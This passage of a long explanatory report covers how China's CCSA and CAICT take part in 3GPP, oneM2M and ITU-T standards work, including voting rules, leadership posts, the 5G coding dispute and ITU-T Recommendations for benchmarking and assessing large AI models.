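# The China Communications Standards Association in 3GPP, oneM2M and ITU-T, and China's part in international AI standards

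## What CCSA and CAICT are, and the bodies in which they work

The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) writes China's standards for telephone networks, internet equipment and related technology. Its members are companies, universities and research institutes. One of the most active is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CCSA is China's partner body in 3GPP, the international project that writes the specifications for mobile networks, and in oneM2M, a smaller project for connected devices. CAICT and other Chinese organisations also propose standards at ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Some of their recent proposals there are for testing large AI models.

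A technical standard is a written specification that many makers agree to follow so that their products work together or buyers can judge them by the same measure. A phone can connect to another company's mast because both companies built to the same standard. Firms that help write a standard know its contents early, and if it requires a technique they have patented, everyone who follows it needs a licence from them. CCSA asks patent holders to declare whether they will license free of charge, on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, or not at all. By 2018, CCSA had dealt with 62 standards involving 210 patents and patent applications, according to *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)* (Zhao, 2018), a set of course slides by a member of its staff.

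States also have reasons other than royalties to promote their technology as standards. In September 2011 3GPP accepted ZUC, a Chinese cipher that CCSA had recommended, for use in 4G networks. ZUC's owners license it free, so royalties can't have been the aim. CCSA's annual report, *2011年度报告* (2012), hails ZUC as the first Chinese-designed cipher to become an international standard and predicts that it will widen China's influence over mobile security. *Standardization in China* describes such episodes as part of a longer history in which China at first adopted international standards in order to trade, then began trying to shape them as its own technology improved.

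### From state monopoly to association

Until 1997 the Chinese government alone planned, funded, approved and published telecommunications standards, and its research institutes drafted them. CCSA was founded on 18 December 2002. By its own account, enterprises and institutes formed it voluntarily, with the approval of the Ministry of Information Industry, then the telecommunications ministry. CCSA absorbed CWTS, the Chinese group that held a partner's seat in 3GPP, and in March 2003 it wrote to ask for that seat. 3GPP (2003) put the request to its partners, noting that CWTS no longer seemed the appropriate holder.

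The reform moved the drafting of standards out of government, but the government still approves the projects and the finished standards. According to Zhao, CCSA draws up an annual plan of projects for the government to approve, then prepares the drafts, which the government approves and publishes. CCSA can also issue standards under its own name, but in 2022 these were still a small share of the work in at least one of its larger committees. Zhang (2022), in *Introduction to CCSA TC6*, counted 219 current projects in the committee for transport and access networks, which covers optical fibre and broadband. Of these, 159 were national or industry standards, which the government publishes, 53 were research documents, and seven were CCSA's own standards.

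CCSA's membership has grown quickly. It had 338 full members, 10 affiliates and 32 observers in 2014, according to *Trends in Standardization Activities in China* (2015), an article in the technical journal of the Japanese operator NTT. By November 2022 it had 1,041 members, according to Zhang. In a 2017 breakdown, manufacturers made up about three quarters of the membership, while network operators, though influential in the industry, made up under 3 per cent.

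Foreign companies can take part in CCSA in limited ways. In a brief description sent to 3GPP in 2003, CCSA said its membership was limited to domestic entities with Chinese government approval, including joint ventures. Nokia Bell is one such venture. NTT's Beijing office followed one of the working groups as an observer.

The technical work goes on in numbered committees, each with its own working groups. TC5 handles wireless communication, for instance, and TC8 network and information security. For AI there is TC602, which has a near neighbour in MIIT/TC1, a committee that the ministry set up for AI standards under its own name. The two held their meetings in the same week of July 2025. SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025) reports CCSA's chairman as saying that they coordinate the preliminary review of standards and have divided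 the responsibilities between them. (SESEC is the European standards bodies' expert office in China, and much of what is available in English on CCSA's recent meetings comes from it.)

### The tie to the ministry

CCSA's 2011 report names two supervising authorities: MIIT, the successor to the ministry of 2002, and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers non-profit bodies. CCSA's closer tie to MIIT is through people. Before he came to the association, Wen Ku, who now chairs its board, ran MIIT's department for science and technology and then its department for information and communication development. He told the interviewer in 3GPP's *China Standards in Support of International Cooperation* that he had long been vice-chairman of CCSA's board when he became the association's secretary-general in 2021.

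Reports from January and July 2026 agree that Wen is chairman and Dai Xiaohui secretary-general, but earlier sources differ on Wen's title. A conference biography in Informa Tech's *BDC Shanghai 2024* (2024) lists him as chairman of the board in June 2024, while a report of a meeting two weeks later still calls him secretary-general. He may well have held both posts for a time. 3GPP's *CCSA questions* (2025), a list of questions for an interview filmed that September, gives him both titles, but the second was out of date by then. CCSA's September newsletter (CCSA, 2025) names Dai as vice-chair and secretary-general when reporting that Dai handed out certificates on 31 July.

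The same two people lead TC485, the national committee for communication standards, which MIIT directly guides. At its meeting of 27 July 2026, Wen passed on the ministry's latest directives and told the committee to follow the ministry's work plans closely, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC485 (Communication) held Second Working Meeting in 2026* (2026). An MIIT vice minister had spoken at CCSA's annual meeting in January. SESEC's *CCSA Sets Key Work Directions for 2026* (2026) adds that a former vice minister, Xi Guohua, chairs the association's strategic guidance committee.

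CCSA is called a "voluntary association", but it is not independent of government, which matters for understanding nearly everything it does. Companies and institutes supply the engineers and most of the ideas, so it would be too much to call it a department of the ministry.

### CAICT's four roles

CAICT is involved in almost every stage of this work, in different capacities. It is primarily a government institute. The NTT article calls it China's only government-funded institution for telecommunications research and says it supports government measures in the field.

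CAICT is a member of CCSA, like Huawei or China Mobile, but an unusually active one. In 2022 one of its staff chaired the working group on access and home networks, and others were vice-chairs of neighbouring groups. In August 2025 CCSA's mobile radio group approved China's first four standards projects for base stations and handsets under 5G-Advanced, the upgrade that follows 5G. CAICT and the network operators lead these projects together.

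CAICT acts under its own name at ITU-T. A September 2025 proposal to reorganise Study Group 21, the ITU-T committee for multimedia, lists CAICT and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications as sources (ITU, 2025).

CAICT also runs laboratories that test phones and other devices, including the CTTL Terminal Labs (CAICT, 2024). In 2025 CCSA authorised it to calculate the carbon footprint of communications products under four CCSA standards, and six products from five companies passed. CAICT also assesses AI products, including foundation models (called "large models" in Chinese sources), which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

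These last two roles can conflict. The 5G-Advanced projects that CAICT leads will set test methods for handsets, and CAICT also tests handsets, so it has an interest in tests that suit its own equipment and bring it business. It also knows better than most which tests can work in practice, and laboratories in other countries sit on standards committees for the same reason. The overlap is a good reason to check who else worked on any test standard that CAICT proposes, though it doesn't show that a given standard is biased.

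### 3GPP, oneM2M and ITU-T compared

| | 3GPP | oneM2M | ITU-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Companies and institutes that belong to one of seven regional or national standards bodies | Mainly companies and institutes that belong to a partner standards body | Governments; also companies, institutes and universities in their own names |
| Who decides | Members settle the technical text; the partner bodies steer the project | Members settle the technical text; the partner bodies steer the project | Study groups of governments and other members; governments have the last word on texts with policy or regulatory implications |
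| What comes out | Specifications for mobile networks and devices | Specifications for linking connected devices and their applications | Recommendations on telecommunications and related technology, now including AI |
| Who must follow it | No one, unless a law or contract says so; in practice anyone whose equipment has to connect | No one, unless a law or contract says so | No one, unless a law or contract says so |

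CCSA's position in 3GPP and oneM2M differs sharply from its position in ITU-T. It helped prepare the founding of oneM2M and is a partner in it. It is also one of the seven Organizational Partners that own and steer 3GPP. A Chinese company takes part in 3GPP's technical work as an Individual Member, through its membership of CCSA. When Zhaoning Wang of China Unicom stood for vice-chair of a 3GPP working group in 2025, the candidate's form listed China Unicom as the member and CCSA as the partner organisation.

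ITU-T has no such seat for CCSA. Its participants are member states, plus companies and other bodies that join as sector members, associates or academic members. ITU's *电信标准化局第1号通函* (2024), a circular from the start of the current four-year period, is addressed to these groups. Participants work in standing committees called study groups, each of which divides its subject into numbered Questions. A rapporteur leads each Question, and editors draft the standards, which ITU-T calls Recommendations. Members submit proposals in documents called contributions.

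The Chinese bodies named on those documents are the ministry, companies and institutes. In May 2025 MIIT and China Telecom jointly submitted a proposal on how study groups might work together (ITU, 2025). MIIT also nominates Chinese candidates for the study groups' leadership, including company staff. For the current period it nominated people from China Unicom and China Telecom. This practice is not peculiar to China, since on the same ITU list Canada's industry ministry nominates employees of Ericsson Canada and Ciena. CCSA itself appears in ITU-T's papers as an outside organisation. A 2024 ITU text on network signalling lists it among the bodies a study group should keep in touch with, alongside its European and North American counterparts, ETSI and ATIS.

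CCSA also doesn't handle China's part in SC 42, the joint AI standards committee of the general standards organisations ISO and IEC. SC 42 is part of JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. The national committee TC28, founded in 1983, is China's counterpart to JTC 1, with two exceptions that don't concern AI. SESEC (2025) describes TC28 as working under the joint guidance of MIIT and the State Administration for Market Regulation. A Chinese proposal on AI can therefore reach an international body by separate routes, though MIIT has a role in each.

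### What CCSA does at home for ITU-T

CCSA has no seat at ITU-T, but it can help prepare what its members submit there. The description it sent to 3GPP in 2003 listed coordinating the submission of contributions to international standards organisations among its tasks. By 2011 it had an internal working group on international standardisation and separate groups for 3GPP and two other bodies. Its annual report says these groups coordinated and guided the work. CCSA's members sent 974 contributions to the ITU that year up to early December, and 8,373 to 3GPP. Most of the effort went into mobile networks, even allowing for the two organisations' different practices.

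CCSA's committees correspond to those of international bodies. Zhao pairs CCSA's security committee with ITU-T's Study Group 17, which also deals with security, and CCSA's internet committee, whose subjects include AI, with three other study groups. Often the same people work in both organizations. Fatai Zhang of Huawei, who gave the 2022 presentation on CCSA's transport and access committee, was then vice-chair of both that committee and its ITU-T counterpart, Study Group 15. People who hold both posts have little need of a formal procedure to learn what ITU-T is about to discuss.

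MIIT also entrusted CCSA with taking applications for public subsidies towards the cost of drafting international standards. According to the NTT article, the subsidies were 420,000 yuan for 29 projects in the first quarter of 2014 and 550,000 yuan for 30 in the second. That is about 14,500 and 18,300 yuan a project, which might pay for a delegate's trip to a meeting but not for the months of engineering behind a standard. Subsidies of this size are unlikely to explain why a large company takes part.

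The documents establish coordination, shared personnel and small subsidies, but not that CCSA checks each Chinese contribution before it goes to ITU-T. CCSA describes its role as to "coordinate" and "guide", which falls short of a duty to review every text. Such a duty would not be unusual. In Japan, a multimedia committee of the Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC) examines Japanese contributions to Study Group 21 and settles positions before meetings. By TTC's count, it handled 22 contributions in the 2024 financial year. CCSA's committees may also review contributions, and their close match with the study groups would make this easy.

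### The meetings with Japan and Korea

CCSA does some of this preparation with standards bodies in Japan and Korea. It meets regularly to exchange information with TTC, the Japanese radio standards body ARIB, and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the Korean counterpart of CCSA and TTC. The 2024 general meeting, in Dunhuang in western China, had 32 participants, including MIIT officials. The delegates discussed the use of AI in telecommunications and how standards might help to make it safe, according to SESEC's *CCSA Held the 18th China-Japan-ROK ICT Standards Meeting* (2024).

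Smaller working groups deal with particular subjects. CCSA hosted a meeting of the one on information security in Beijing on 6 and 7 August 2025. A department head from CAICT's security institute presided, with a Korean and a Japanese co-chair, and 21 delegates took part in person or online. They discussed 11 papers, six from Korea and five from China. Four of the Chinese papers were about AI and security: a governance framework, the effect of AI on cloud computing, the use of AI in settings such as power grids, and network defence. The fifth gave China's views on the restructuring of Study Group 17. One Korean paper was also about the restructuring, and another was about the remit of the study group's AI team.

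CCSA reports that the delegates agreed on several points but does not say which. The agreement could not bind anyone at ITU-T, where each country and company still speaks for itself. Such meetings help delegates learn their neighbours' positions early, so they can drop or adjust a proposal that would meet opposition.

Study Group 17 did change some months later. In April 2026 ITU's *电信标准化局第133号通函* (2026), a circular to member states, announced the approval of two revised Questions, one on secure application services and one on digital identity. The digital identity Question had absorbed a third Question. Every government that replied to the consultation was in favour. The circular contains nothing that links the change to the Beijing meeting, and the merger is weak evidence of anybody's influence because no government opposed it.

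## Taking part in 3GPP and oneM2M through CCSA

A company that belongs to CCSA still has to apply, through CCSA, to become an Individual Member of 3GPP. The Working Procedures in force since 7 February 2025 require an applicant to name the technical groups it wants to work in, and to undertake to contribute and to use the results as far as it can (3GPP, 2025). A member must still follow the patent policy of the partner organization it joined through, so a firm that joined through CCSA declares its patents to CCSA.

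Members act "in their own right" and are responsible for their own contributions. CCSA coordinates them to some degree in China, but at meetings companies such as Huawei and ZTE represent themselves.

The Chinese seat passed slowly from CWTS to CCSA. In its request of March 2003, CCSA proposed signing the agreement in Shanghai the next month, but 3GPP put the matter on the agenda of a partners' meeting in Ottawa on 2 May and left the signing for later. 3GPP eventually admitted CCSA and the US body ATIS together at a ceremony in France, according to Microwave Journal. Some accounts date CCSA's entry to 2004, perhaps counting from the signing. The date matters little, since Chinese engineers had already worked in 3GPP for years.

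A company may also join through a partner outside its home country. CATT, a Chinese research institute in the Datang group, supplies a vice-chair of RAN2, one of the radio working groups. According to 3GPP, that vice-chair participates through ETSI, the European partner. Large companies often register several units through several partners, which matters for voting.

### From proposal to consensus

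Three Technical Specification Groups divide the work: one for radio (RAN), one for services and system architecture (SA), and one for the core network and terminals (CT). Their working groups do the drafting, and the three groups meet in plenary four times a year to approve the results.

New work starts with a work item, which describes the planned specification and its schedule. At least four Individual Members must support it, and someone must serve as rapporteur, the contact for technical questions and progress. The rule doesn't require the four to be separate companies, so four units of one firm would formally qualify. Once the plenary approves the item, 3GPP's coordinating committee adopts it unless a member or partner raises a substantial objection by the end of the following month.

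Members then submit contributions with proposed text. Once a specification is stable, they propose changes through formal change requests. According to What the Spec's *Inside one plenary*, an outside digest of the records, 568 people registered for the SA plenary in Singapore in June 2026. They had 346 documents from 62 sources to consider, with 689 separate change requests, and approved 30 new work and study items and 26 specifications and reports. Nobody can redraft much at that pace, so a company that wants to shape a text has to do it earlier, in the working groups.

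Groups are supposed to decide by consensus, which 3GPP defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous. If a large majority wants one approach and a small minority keeps opposing it, the chair can declare a "working agreement", and work continues on the majority's approach. An opponent can force a vote by challenging the agreement up to a week before the next meeting. If the agreement falls short of the voting threshold, the group must reverse the changes and keep looking for consensus.

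Such votes are rare. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists 17 ballots on technical matters between April 2021 and December 2024, seven of them on working agreements, and well over a hundred elections of chairs and vice-chairs. The voting rules probably have most of their effect without a vote, because a chair who can see that a third of those present would vote no has little reason to press on.

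### How large a bloc must be

A proposal passes if at least 71% of the votes cast are in favour. Abstentions don't count as votes cast, so each one lowers the number of votes needed to pass or block a proposal.

According to SESEC, 3GPP had 764 Individual Members from 45 countries and regions in October 2021. China had the most, with 185. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical ballot in which all 764 took part.

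| Votes cast | Votes needed to carry | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 57 | 24 |
| 100 | 71 | 30 |
| 200 | 142 | 59 |
| 764 | 543 | 222 |

If all 185 Chinese members had voted the same way in that hypothetical ballot, they would have been 37 votes short of blocking a proposal and much further short of passing one. Real ballots are held in individual groups among the members who attend, so the Chinese share may be higher or lower.

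Blocking a proposal also doesn't get a rival one adopted. When options A and B compete, the chair puts A to the vote first, then B if A fails. Thirty opponents out of 100 can defeat A, but B then needs 71 votes to pass. A determined minority is therefore likely to cause a delay or a compromise.

### Who earns a vote

A member can usually vote from the second face-to-face meeting it attends, provided it hasn't missed three in a row in between. It loses the vote after three consecutive absences. Online meetings have slightly different rules. A member with a vote can also vote by proxy for up to five others.

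This favours companies that can afford to send many people. 3GPP (2021) listed members' voting rights in RAN3, another radio working group, in February 2021. Nokia had at least 14 votes and Ericsson at least 13. Units with Huawei's name had 12 through six partners, and its subsidiaries HiSilicon and Futurewei brought the total to 15 through all seven. China Mobile had eight, all through CCSA. CAICT was listed without a vote because it had attended none of the six meetings that counted towards voting rights.

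Many of the Nokia and Ericsson units had attended alternate meetings, as one would expect if the same delegates registered for different units in turn. The rules permit this, since a delegate may represent only one member at a meeting but need not work for that member. The big equipment makers therefore commonly multiplied their votes through subsidiaries, and Huawei's total was close to Nokia's and Ericsson's.

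In February 2024, 3GPP limited the practice by capping a corporate group at 16 votes in a ballot, with at most eight through any one partner (3GPP, 2025). If the caps had applied to the 2021 list, Nokia would have lost one vote, because nine of its units had joined through ETSI, while Huawei would have kept all 15 of its votes.

If 100 votes are cast, two companies at the cap of 16 votes each could block a proposal, but passing one would take five. A company whose units all joined through CCSA can cast at most eight votes, so it would take four such companies to block a proposal.

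### The dispute over 5G coding

The number of votes Chinese firms have does not show whether they vote together. The best-known test of that is the 2016 choice of error-correcting codes for 5G, which add extra bits to a transmission so that the receiver can repair errors. Huawei championed polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published in 2009. Qualcomm, Samsung and others wanted low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, an older family.

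At a meeting in Lisbon in October 2016, the radio working group RAN1 chose LDPC for long blocks of data. Lenovo, a Chinese company, and its subsidiary Motorola Mobility backed LDPC at that meeting. In Reno the following month, Lenovo joined Huawei and most other large Chinese firms in backing polar codes for the uses still undecided. The group divided these uses, choosing LDPC for the rest of the data traffic and polar codes for the control channels, which carry short messages such as instructions telling a phone when to transmit.

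The argument came back in May 2018, when commentators on Chinese social media accused Lenovo of betraying Huawei. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, publicly defended the company, and Huawei issued a statement thanking Lenovo for its support.

Lenovo's choice in Lisbon is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese firms simply vote as instructed. But they mostly took the same side in Reno, and the anger of 2018 suggests what a Chinese company risks at home if it sides against the others. Even together, they won the smaller share of the compromise, roughly as expected for a large minority. The compromise has lasted, and *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026), a set of slides by the SA chair and a former RAN chair, reports that engineers plan to reuse both codes in 6G as far as they are suitable.

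### Turning the result into a Chinese standard

3GPP is not a legal entity, and it relies on its partners to turn its specifications into national or regional standards. The partners jointly own the copyright. Each must use its "best endeavours" to convert the specifications through its normal process and in good time. 3GPP urges partners not to change the technical content, though they may add non-technical text and state which options they have selected. In China, CCSA converts the specifications through its ordinary procedure, in which the government approves and publishes national and industry standards.

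Governments, including China's, can also get an option into a 3GPP specification without a vote. If a country's regulations require a particular option, 3GPP must include it, and the technical groups "should not debate" whether to do so.

### What CCSA decides as a partner

CCSA itself helps govern 3GPP as one of its Organizational Partners. These partners set 3GPP's strategy, scope and funding, create or close the top-level technical groups, and hear appeals about procedure. They admit new partners jointly with the industry bodies that advise 3GPP on market needs. In November 2025, a partners' meeting unanimously admitted IALA, an intergovernmental organisation for marine navigation aids, as an advisory partner (3GPP, 2025).

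The partners also sit on the Project Co-ordination Group, which amends the Working Procedures, allocates resources and appoints the chairs whom the three plenaries have elected. Each partner has one vote there, and the threshold is again 71%. If all seven partners vote, five can carry a decision (71.4%) and three can block it. CCSA would therefore need two other partners to block a change in the rules, while Japan's two partner bodies, voting together, would need one.

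The partners met on 12 and 13 May 2026 at ETSI's headquarters in France. ARIB's *3GPP PCG#56/OP#55会合概要報告* (2026) records that they approved the 2026 budget and discussed how to account for visa problems when choosing where to meet. A separate group on efficiency met alongside them and discussed the growing size of meetings, decision-making by consensus and the increasing complexity of the specifications.

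Visas affect whether a member can vote or raise an objection, because only those in the room may do so at a face-to-face meeting. A member whose delegates are kept away from three meetings in a row loses its vote. The meetings are also large. Over 1,500 people attended the radio working groups in Bengaluru in August 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* (2025), and 3GPP (2025) counted 1,500 experts across the working groups in Dallas that November.

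The Project Co-ordination Group has had a reminder about consensus added to every technical agenda, asking members to sustain objections only "as a very last resort". Jain and Chen present it under a heading about "no 'easy' objections". The reminder is a request and doesn't change the voting rules, so a minority can still keep objecting.

### Who chairs the groups

Chairs have considerable discretion. They decide when to call a vote, when to declare a working agreement and which of two rival options to put first. However, the rules require them to be impartial, and a group can vote to dismiss them. Firms also compete for these posts because the posts bring early knowledge and standing.

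According to SESEC, Chinese firms' share of chairs and vice-chairs rose from 17% in 2012 to 19% in 2017 and 36% in October 2021. By then, Chinese firms held 20 posts, ahead of the United States with 12 and South Korea with seven.

The share has since levelled off. In November 2025 3GPP listed the holders of all 56 posts for its newsletter. Chinese companies held 19 of them, or 34%, including five of the 18 chairs. Counting Motorola Mobility, which Lenovo owns, they held 20 posts and six chairs. Huawei chaired the CT plenary and the working group on network management. China Mobile chaired a core network group and, through its design institute, RAN1. Tencent chaired the media group. Samsung and Intel chaired the other two plenaries. Most of these terms last two years, so the list is still a fair guide to 2026.

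New rules from February 2025 make it harder for Chinese companies to gain more leadership posts. Each company that puts up a candidate now has a home designation, based on the location of its headquarters. No more than two of a working group's three elected leaders may share a designation, and if two have shared one for four years running, only one leader may have that designation for the next four. Neither limit applies if nobody else stands. A company that joins through a foreign partner keeps its home designation, so CATT's vice-chair in RAN2 sits through ETSI but counts under CCSA. In late 2025 Chinese firms held two of the three posts in three working groups, not counting Motorola Mobility.

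### AI in 5G and 6G

3GPP first included AI in its specifications as a way to run the network. Release 19 of the specifications, completed in late 2025, includes a framework for machine-learning models in the radio link. A model can predict which beam will serve a phone best, how the radio channel is about to change, or where the phone is. Each model runs on one side of the link, either in the phone or in the network.

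Release 20, now in progress, extends the work to two-sided models, in which the phone compresses a description of the radio channel and the base station reconstructs it. The two halves of the model have to match, but different companies usually make the phone and the base station, so the work also covers training across vendors. RAN1 leads these items, so its chair, who is from China Mobile's design institute, runs the meetings where firms settle them. Other items use AI inside the radio network, for instance to predict a phone's path from one base station to the next.

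AI takes up much more of the work on 6G. At one meeting of the group that writes service requirements, 28% of contributions were about AI, the same share as for the system and its operation. The 6G architecture study, due in March 2027, covers building AI into the network and coordinating AI agents. Jain and Chen think the radio working groups have identified far too many uses for AI, and see no clear way to choose among them. They add that 6G must also work without AI.

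*What the Spec* reports that at the June 2026 plenary in Singapore, the SA chair agreed to inform the partners, through the Project Co-ordination Group, about the legal requirements for a dataset to train an AI model specific to 3GPP's work. If 3GPP goes ahead with such a model, CCSA will have a say as a partner, which it doesn't have over the technical items.

China Mobile led one of the main 6G studies, on scenarios and requirements for the radio network. GMT8 Press's *China Mobile led the completion of the 3GPP 6G Scenarios and Technical* (2026) reports that the RAN plenary completed the study in June 2026, with China Mobile as rapporteur. The study sets criteria for later work on matters such as coverage, energy use and the move from 5G.

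A study's leaders don't necessarily decide its hardest questions. At the same round of meetings, the RAN chair said "no decisions were possible" on the options for moving from 5G to 6G, according to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21 which will specify 6G RAN, Core* (2026). But the plenaries approved a timetable for Release 21, which will contain the first 6G specifications. The chairs had proposed finishing the release in March 2029.

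### oneM2M

CCSA has a similar role in oneM2M, a smaller project. It was one of seven standards bodies that founded oneM2M in July 2012, along with ETSI, Korea's TTA, Japan's ARIB and TTC, and two American bodies, ATIS and TIA. oneM2M released its first set of specifications in early 2015.

The oneM2M specifications describe a layer of software between connected devices and the applications that use them. A city that buys parking sensors from one maker and street lamps from another may otherwise need separate software for each. With oneM2M, both kinds of device register with a common platform and store their readings there. Applications with the right permissions can then look up the data or subscribe to notifications of changes. The platform also handles security and device management, and it runs over existing networks, including 3GPP networks.

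ITU-T has adopted much of oneM2M's work. In 2018 it issued oneM2M's functional architecture as Recommendation Y.4500.1, and it has published other oneM2M specifications in the same series. As a oneM2M partner, CCSA therefore helped prepare texts that became ITU-T Recommendations, although it has no seat in ITU-T.

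## Taking a large-model test standard through ITU-T

ITU-T's standards for testing large AI models start as proposals from its own members, whereas the oneM2M specifications were largely finished when ITU-T adopted them. The main group for this work is Question 5 of Study Group 21 (Q5/21), which deals with AI in multimedia. One of its standards, Recommendation F.748.44, describes how to benchmark a foundation model, so that buyers can compare it with others.

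ITU-T registered the draft on 19 June 2024, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). Registration turns a proposal into a work item with named editors, and this one has four. Members then submit contributions suggesting edits, and the editors issue a new version whenever the text changes. Q5/21's editors issued 165 such documents in 2025, according to a survey of telecommunications standards by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *情報通信分野のデジュール標準に関する動向調査* (2026).

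The draft went to the study group's first meeting of the current period, held in Geneva from 13 to 24 January 2025 with 499 participants from 39 countries. On the last day, the study group gave the draft its consent, the formal decision that a text is ready for approval. The group consented to 43 drafts at that meeting, 16 of them from Q5/21 (ITU, 2025), so, as at 3GPP's plenaries, there was little time to redraft any of them.

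Consent starts AAP, the faster of ITU-T's two approval routes. ITU announces a "last call", during which members can comment online. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise the people concerned try to resolve the comments, and the text can then go to an additional review or back to the study group. A draft can also fail or move to the slower route, TAP. ITU's notices have a code for each of these outcomes.

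ITU-T approved F.748.44 on 16 March 2025, 51 days after consent. The approval has the code "A", and approval after an additional review of comments has a different code, so it is unlikely that anyone objected seriously. The process took just under nine months.

### Why other texts took longer

F.748.77, the general framework for assessing foundation models, took more than three times as long. ITU registered it on 22 August 2023, ten months before F.748.44, but the study group did not consent to it until 17 October 2025. Approval followed 58 days later, on 14 December. Drafting, which comes before AAP, took up nearly all of the extra time. The framework had seven editors and a wider subject, which may have slowed agreement.

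F.748.74, on models that handle several kinds of data such as text, images and sound, was also delayed before AAP began. An editor put the draft forward for consent on 15 October 2025 and revised it the next day. ITU (2026) records that the working party that Q5/21 belongs to consented to it on 1 May 2026, at a meeting in Spain. It was in force by mid-June. The Japanese survey instead lists it among the 2025 consents, perhaps because the draft had "Consent" in its title.

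The working party consented to the October revision, so nobody spent the months in between rewriting it. Three other drafts on foundation models were held up with it, which suggests a common obstacle, such as a shortage of time in October or an objection that was later dropped. ITU gives no reason in its public summary, and only members can read the *Report of Working Party 3/21* (2026), which covers the October meeting.

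| Recommendation | Subject | Route | Study group or working party agreed the draft | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.44 | Benchmark for foundation models | AAP | 24 January 2025 | 16 March 2025 |
| F.748.77 | General assessment framework | AAP | 17 October 2025 | 14 December 2025 |
| F.748.74 | Evaluation of multimodal models | AAP | 1 May 2026 | June 2026 |
| F.748.56 | Framework for AI-generated content | TAP | January 2025 | October 2025 |
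| F.748.57 | Assessment of generative AI applications | TAP | January 2025 | October 2025 |

### When governments are consulted

Under TAP, the study group "determines" that a draft is ready, and ITU then formally consults governments. At its January 2025 meeting, the study group determined two drafts on generative AI, F.748.56 and F.748.57. ITU's *电信标准化局第24号通函* (2025), a circular of 15 April, gave member states until 24 September to say whether the study group could consider the drafts for approval. At least 70% of those replying had to agree. A government that refused had to explain why and suggest changes that would help the work progress.

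AI Standards Hub's *Recommendation F.748.57* (2025) lists both drafts as October 2025 editions, so they were approved about nine months after the study group settled the text in January. F.748.44 came out of the same meeting but was in force seven months before them.

TAP is meant for texts with policy or regulatory implications, but its use in Q5/21 is hard to predict from a text's subject, so it is not a reliable sign that a text is politically sensitive. F.748.56 includes methods and metrics for evaluating generative models, much like the texts that went through AAP. The three Q5/21 texts that the study group approved under TAP in July 2026 concern power-grid maintenance, robots that inspect road tunnels and the sounds of electrical equipment.

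A draft can also fail under TAP. In October 2025 Study Group 13, which deals with future networks, did not approve draft Y.2086 and stopped work on it, according to ITU.

### What the texts ask of a tester

F.748.44 covers six qualities of a model: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Robustness is how well a model handles faulty or altered input. The test data should include multiple-choice and open-ended questions at different levels of difficulty, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*. Testers can score answers automatically or have people judge them. Software can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended ones often need a human judge.

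F.748.77 describes the procedure around such a test. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, a summary from a digital-policy project, lists five stages. Suppose a phone company wants a model to answer customers' questions about their bills:

1. The company analyses its needs. It chooses among the framework's dimensions, which are functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and applicability.
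2. It prepares a test environment and data, say 1,000 questions with agreed answers, 100 of them badly misspelt.
3. It runs the model and marks the answers.
4. It analyses the results. The model might get 930 questions right overall but only 60 of the misspelt ones, a weakness that the total hides.
5. It may publish the results.

The framework also requires test tools to give consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models. These requirements are sensible, especially when the testing organisation also helped write the standard.

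F.748.74 is more specific about scoring. For speech, one of its metrics is the word error rate, which is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. A model that mishears two words of a 20-word sentence and misses a third has an error rate of 15%. Another metric, BLEU, measures how far a model's wording overlaps with a reference text. It takes little computation, but a good answer in different words can score badly.

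Neither F.748.44 nor F.748.77 appears to set a pass mark. F.748.44's table of contents has no clause on minimum scores, and CADE's summary of F.748.77 mentions none. In the example above, the phone company would have to decide whether 60 out of 100 was good enough. If a supplier said only that it had tested a model according to F.748.44, a buyer would know how the model was tested but not how well it did.

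The texts also don't appear to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user build a weapon or break into a computer network. F.748.77's security dimension covers whether a model withstands hostile inputs and operates safely in use, but a model could do well on both and still be able to help an attacker. The texts therefore don't provide an international safety standard for the most capable models.

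### How much of this is CAICT's work

ITU's work programme names editors but not their employers, and the space for supporting members is blank for both F.748.44 and F.748.77. The record of the May 2026 meeting does give employers, and it lists Yuntao Wang, one of F.748.44's four editors, at CAICT. Wang was also rapporteur of the Question in the previous period, with Qing Liu, another of the four, as an associate, according to ITU's *Artificial intelligence-enabled multimedia applications*. Wang therefore led the group when work on the benchmark began.

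One of F.748.77's seven editors, Xiaofei Dong, is also at CAICT, and another, Yuwei Wang, is at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This evidence shows that CAICT had a leading part in F.748.44 and a smaller documented part in F.748.77. It doesn't establish who first proposed either text or wrote most of it.

On 22 September 2025, CAICT, the power company State Grid and the Chinese research institute Zhejiang Lab jointly proposed a standard for measuring how fast a large language model responds. ITU's *Performance evaluation methods for large language model inference service* (2025) lists all three as sources. The planned metrics include the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a system processes per second and the wait before the first token appears. By 17 October, the study group had accepted the proposal as a new work item.

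CAICT also works on drafts that are closer to completion. It was the sole submitter of *F.AICP-IO: Proposed editorial updates for Consent* (2025), a set of edits for the same October meeting to a draft on running AI models efficiently in the cloud. In May 2026, Q5/21 started seven new work items, whose editors all come from Chinese organisations. CAICT staff are editors of six, including one on evaluating AI tools for software development, where all four editors are from CAICT.

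Neither F.748.44 nor F.748.77 is documented as a Chinese test standard that CAICT brought to ITU-T for adoption. Their work-programme entries leave the references field blank and don't mention a Chinese standard. A link is still plausible, because CAICT also assesses models in China and the same people may well use similar methods in both settings. Confirming it would take a comparison of the texts or a statement by the editors.

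### Who else takes part

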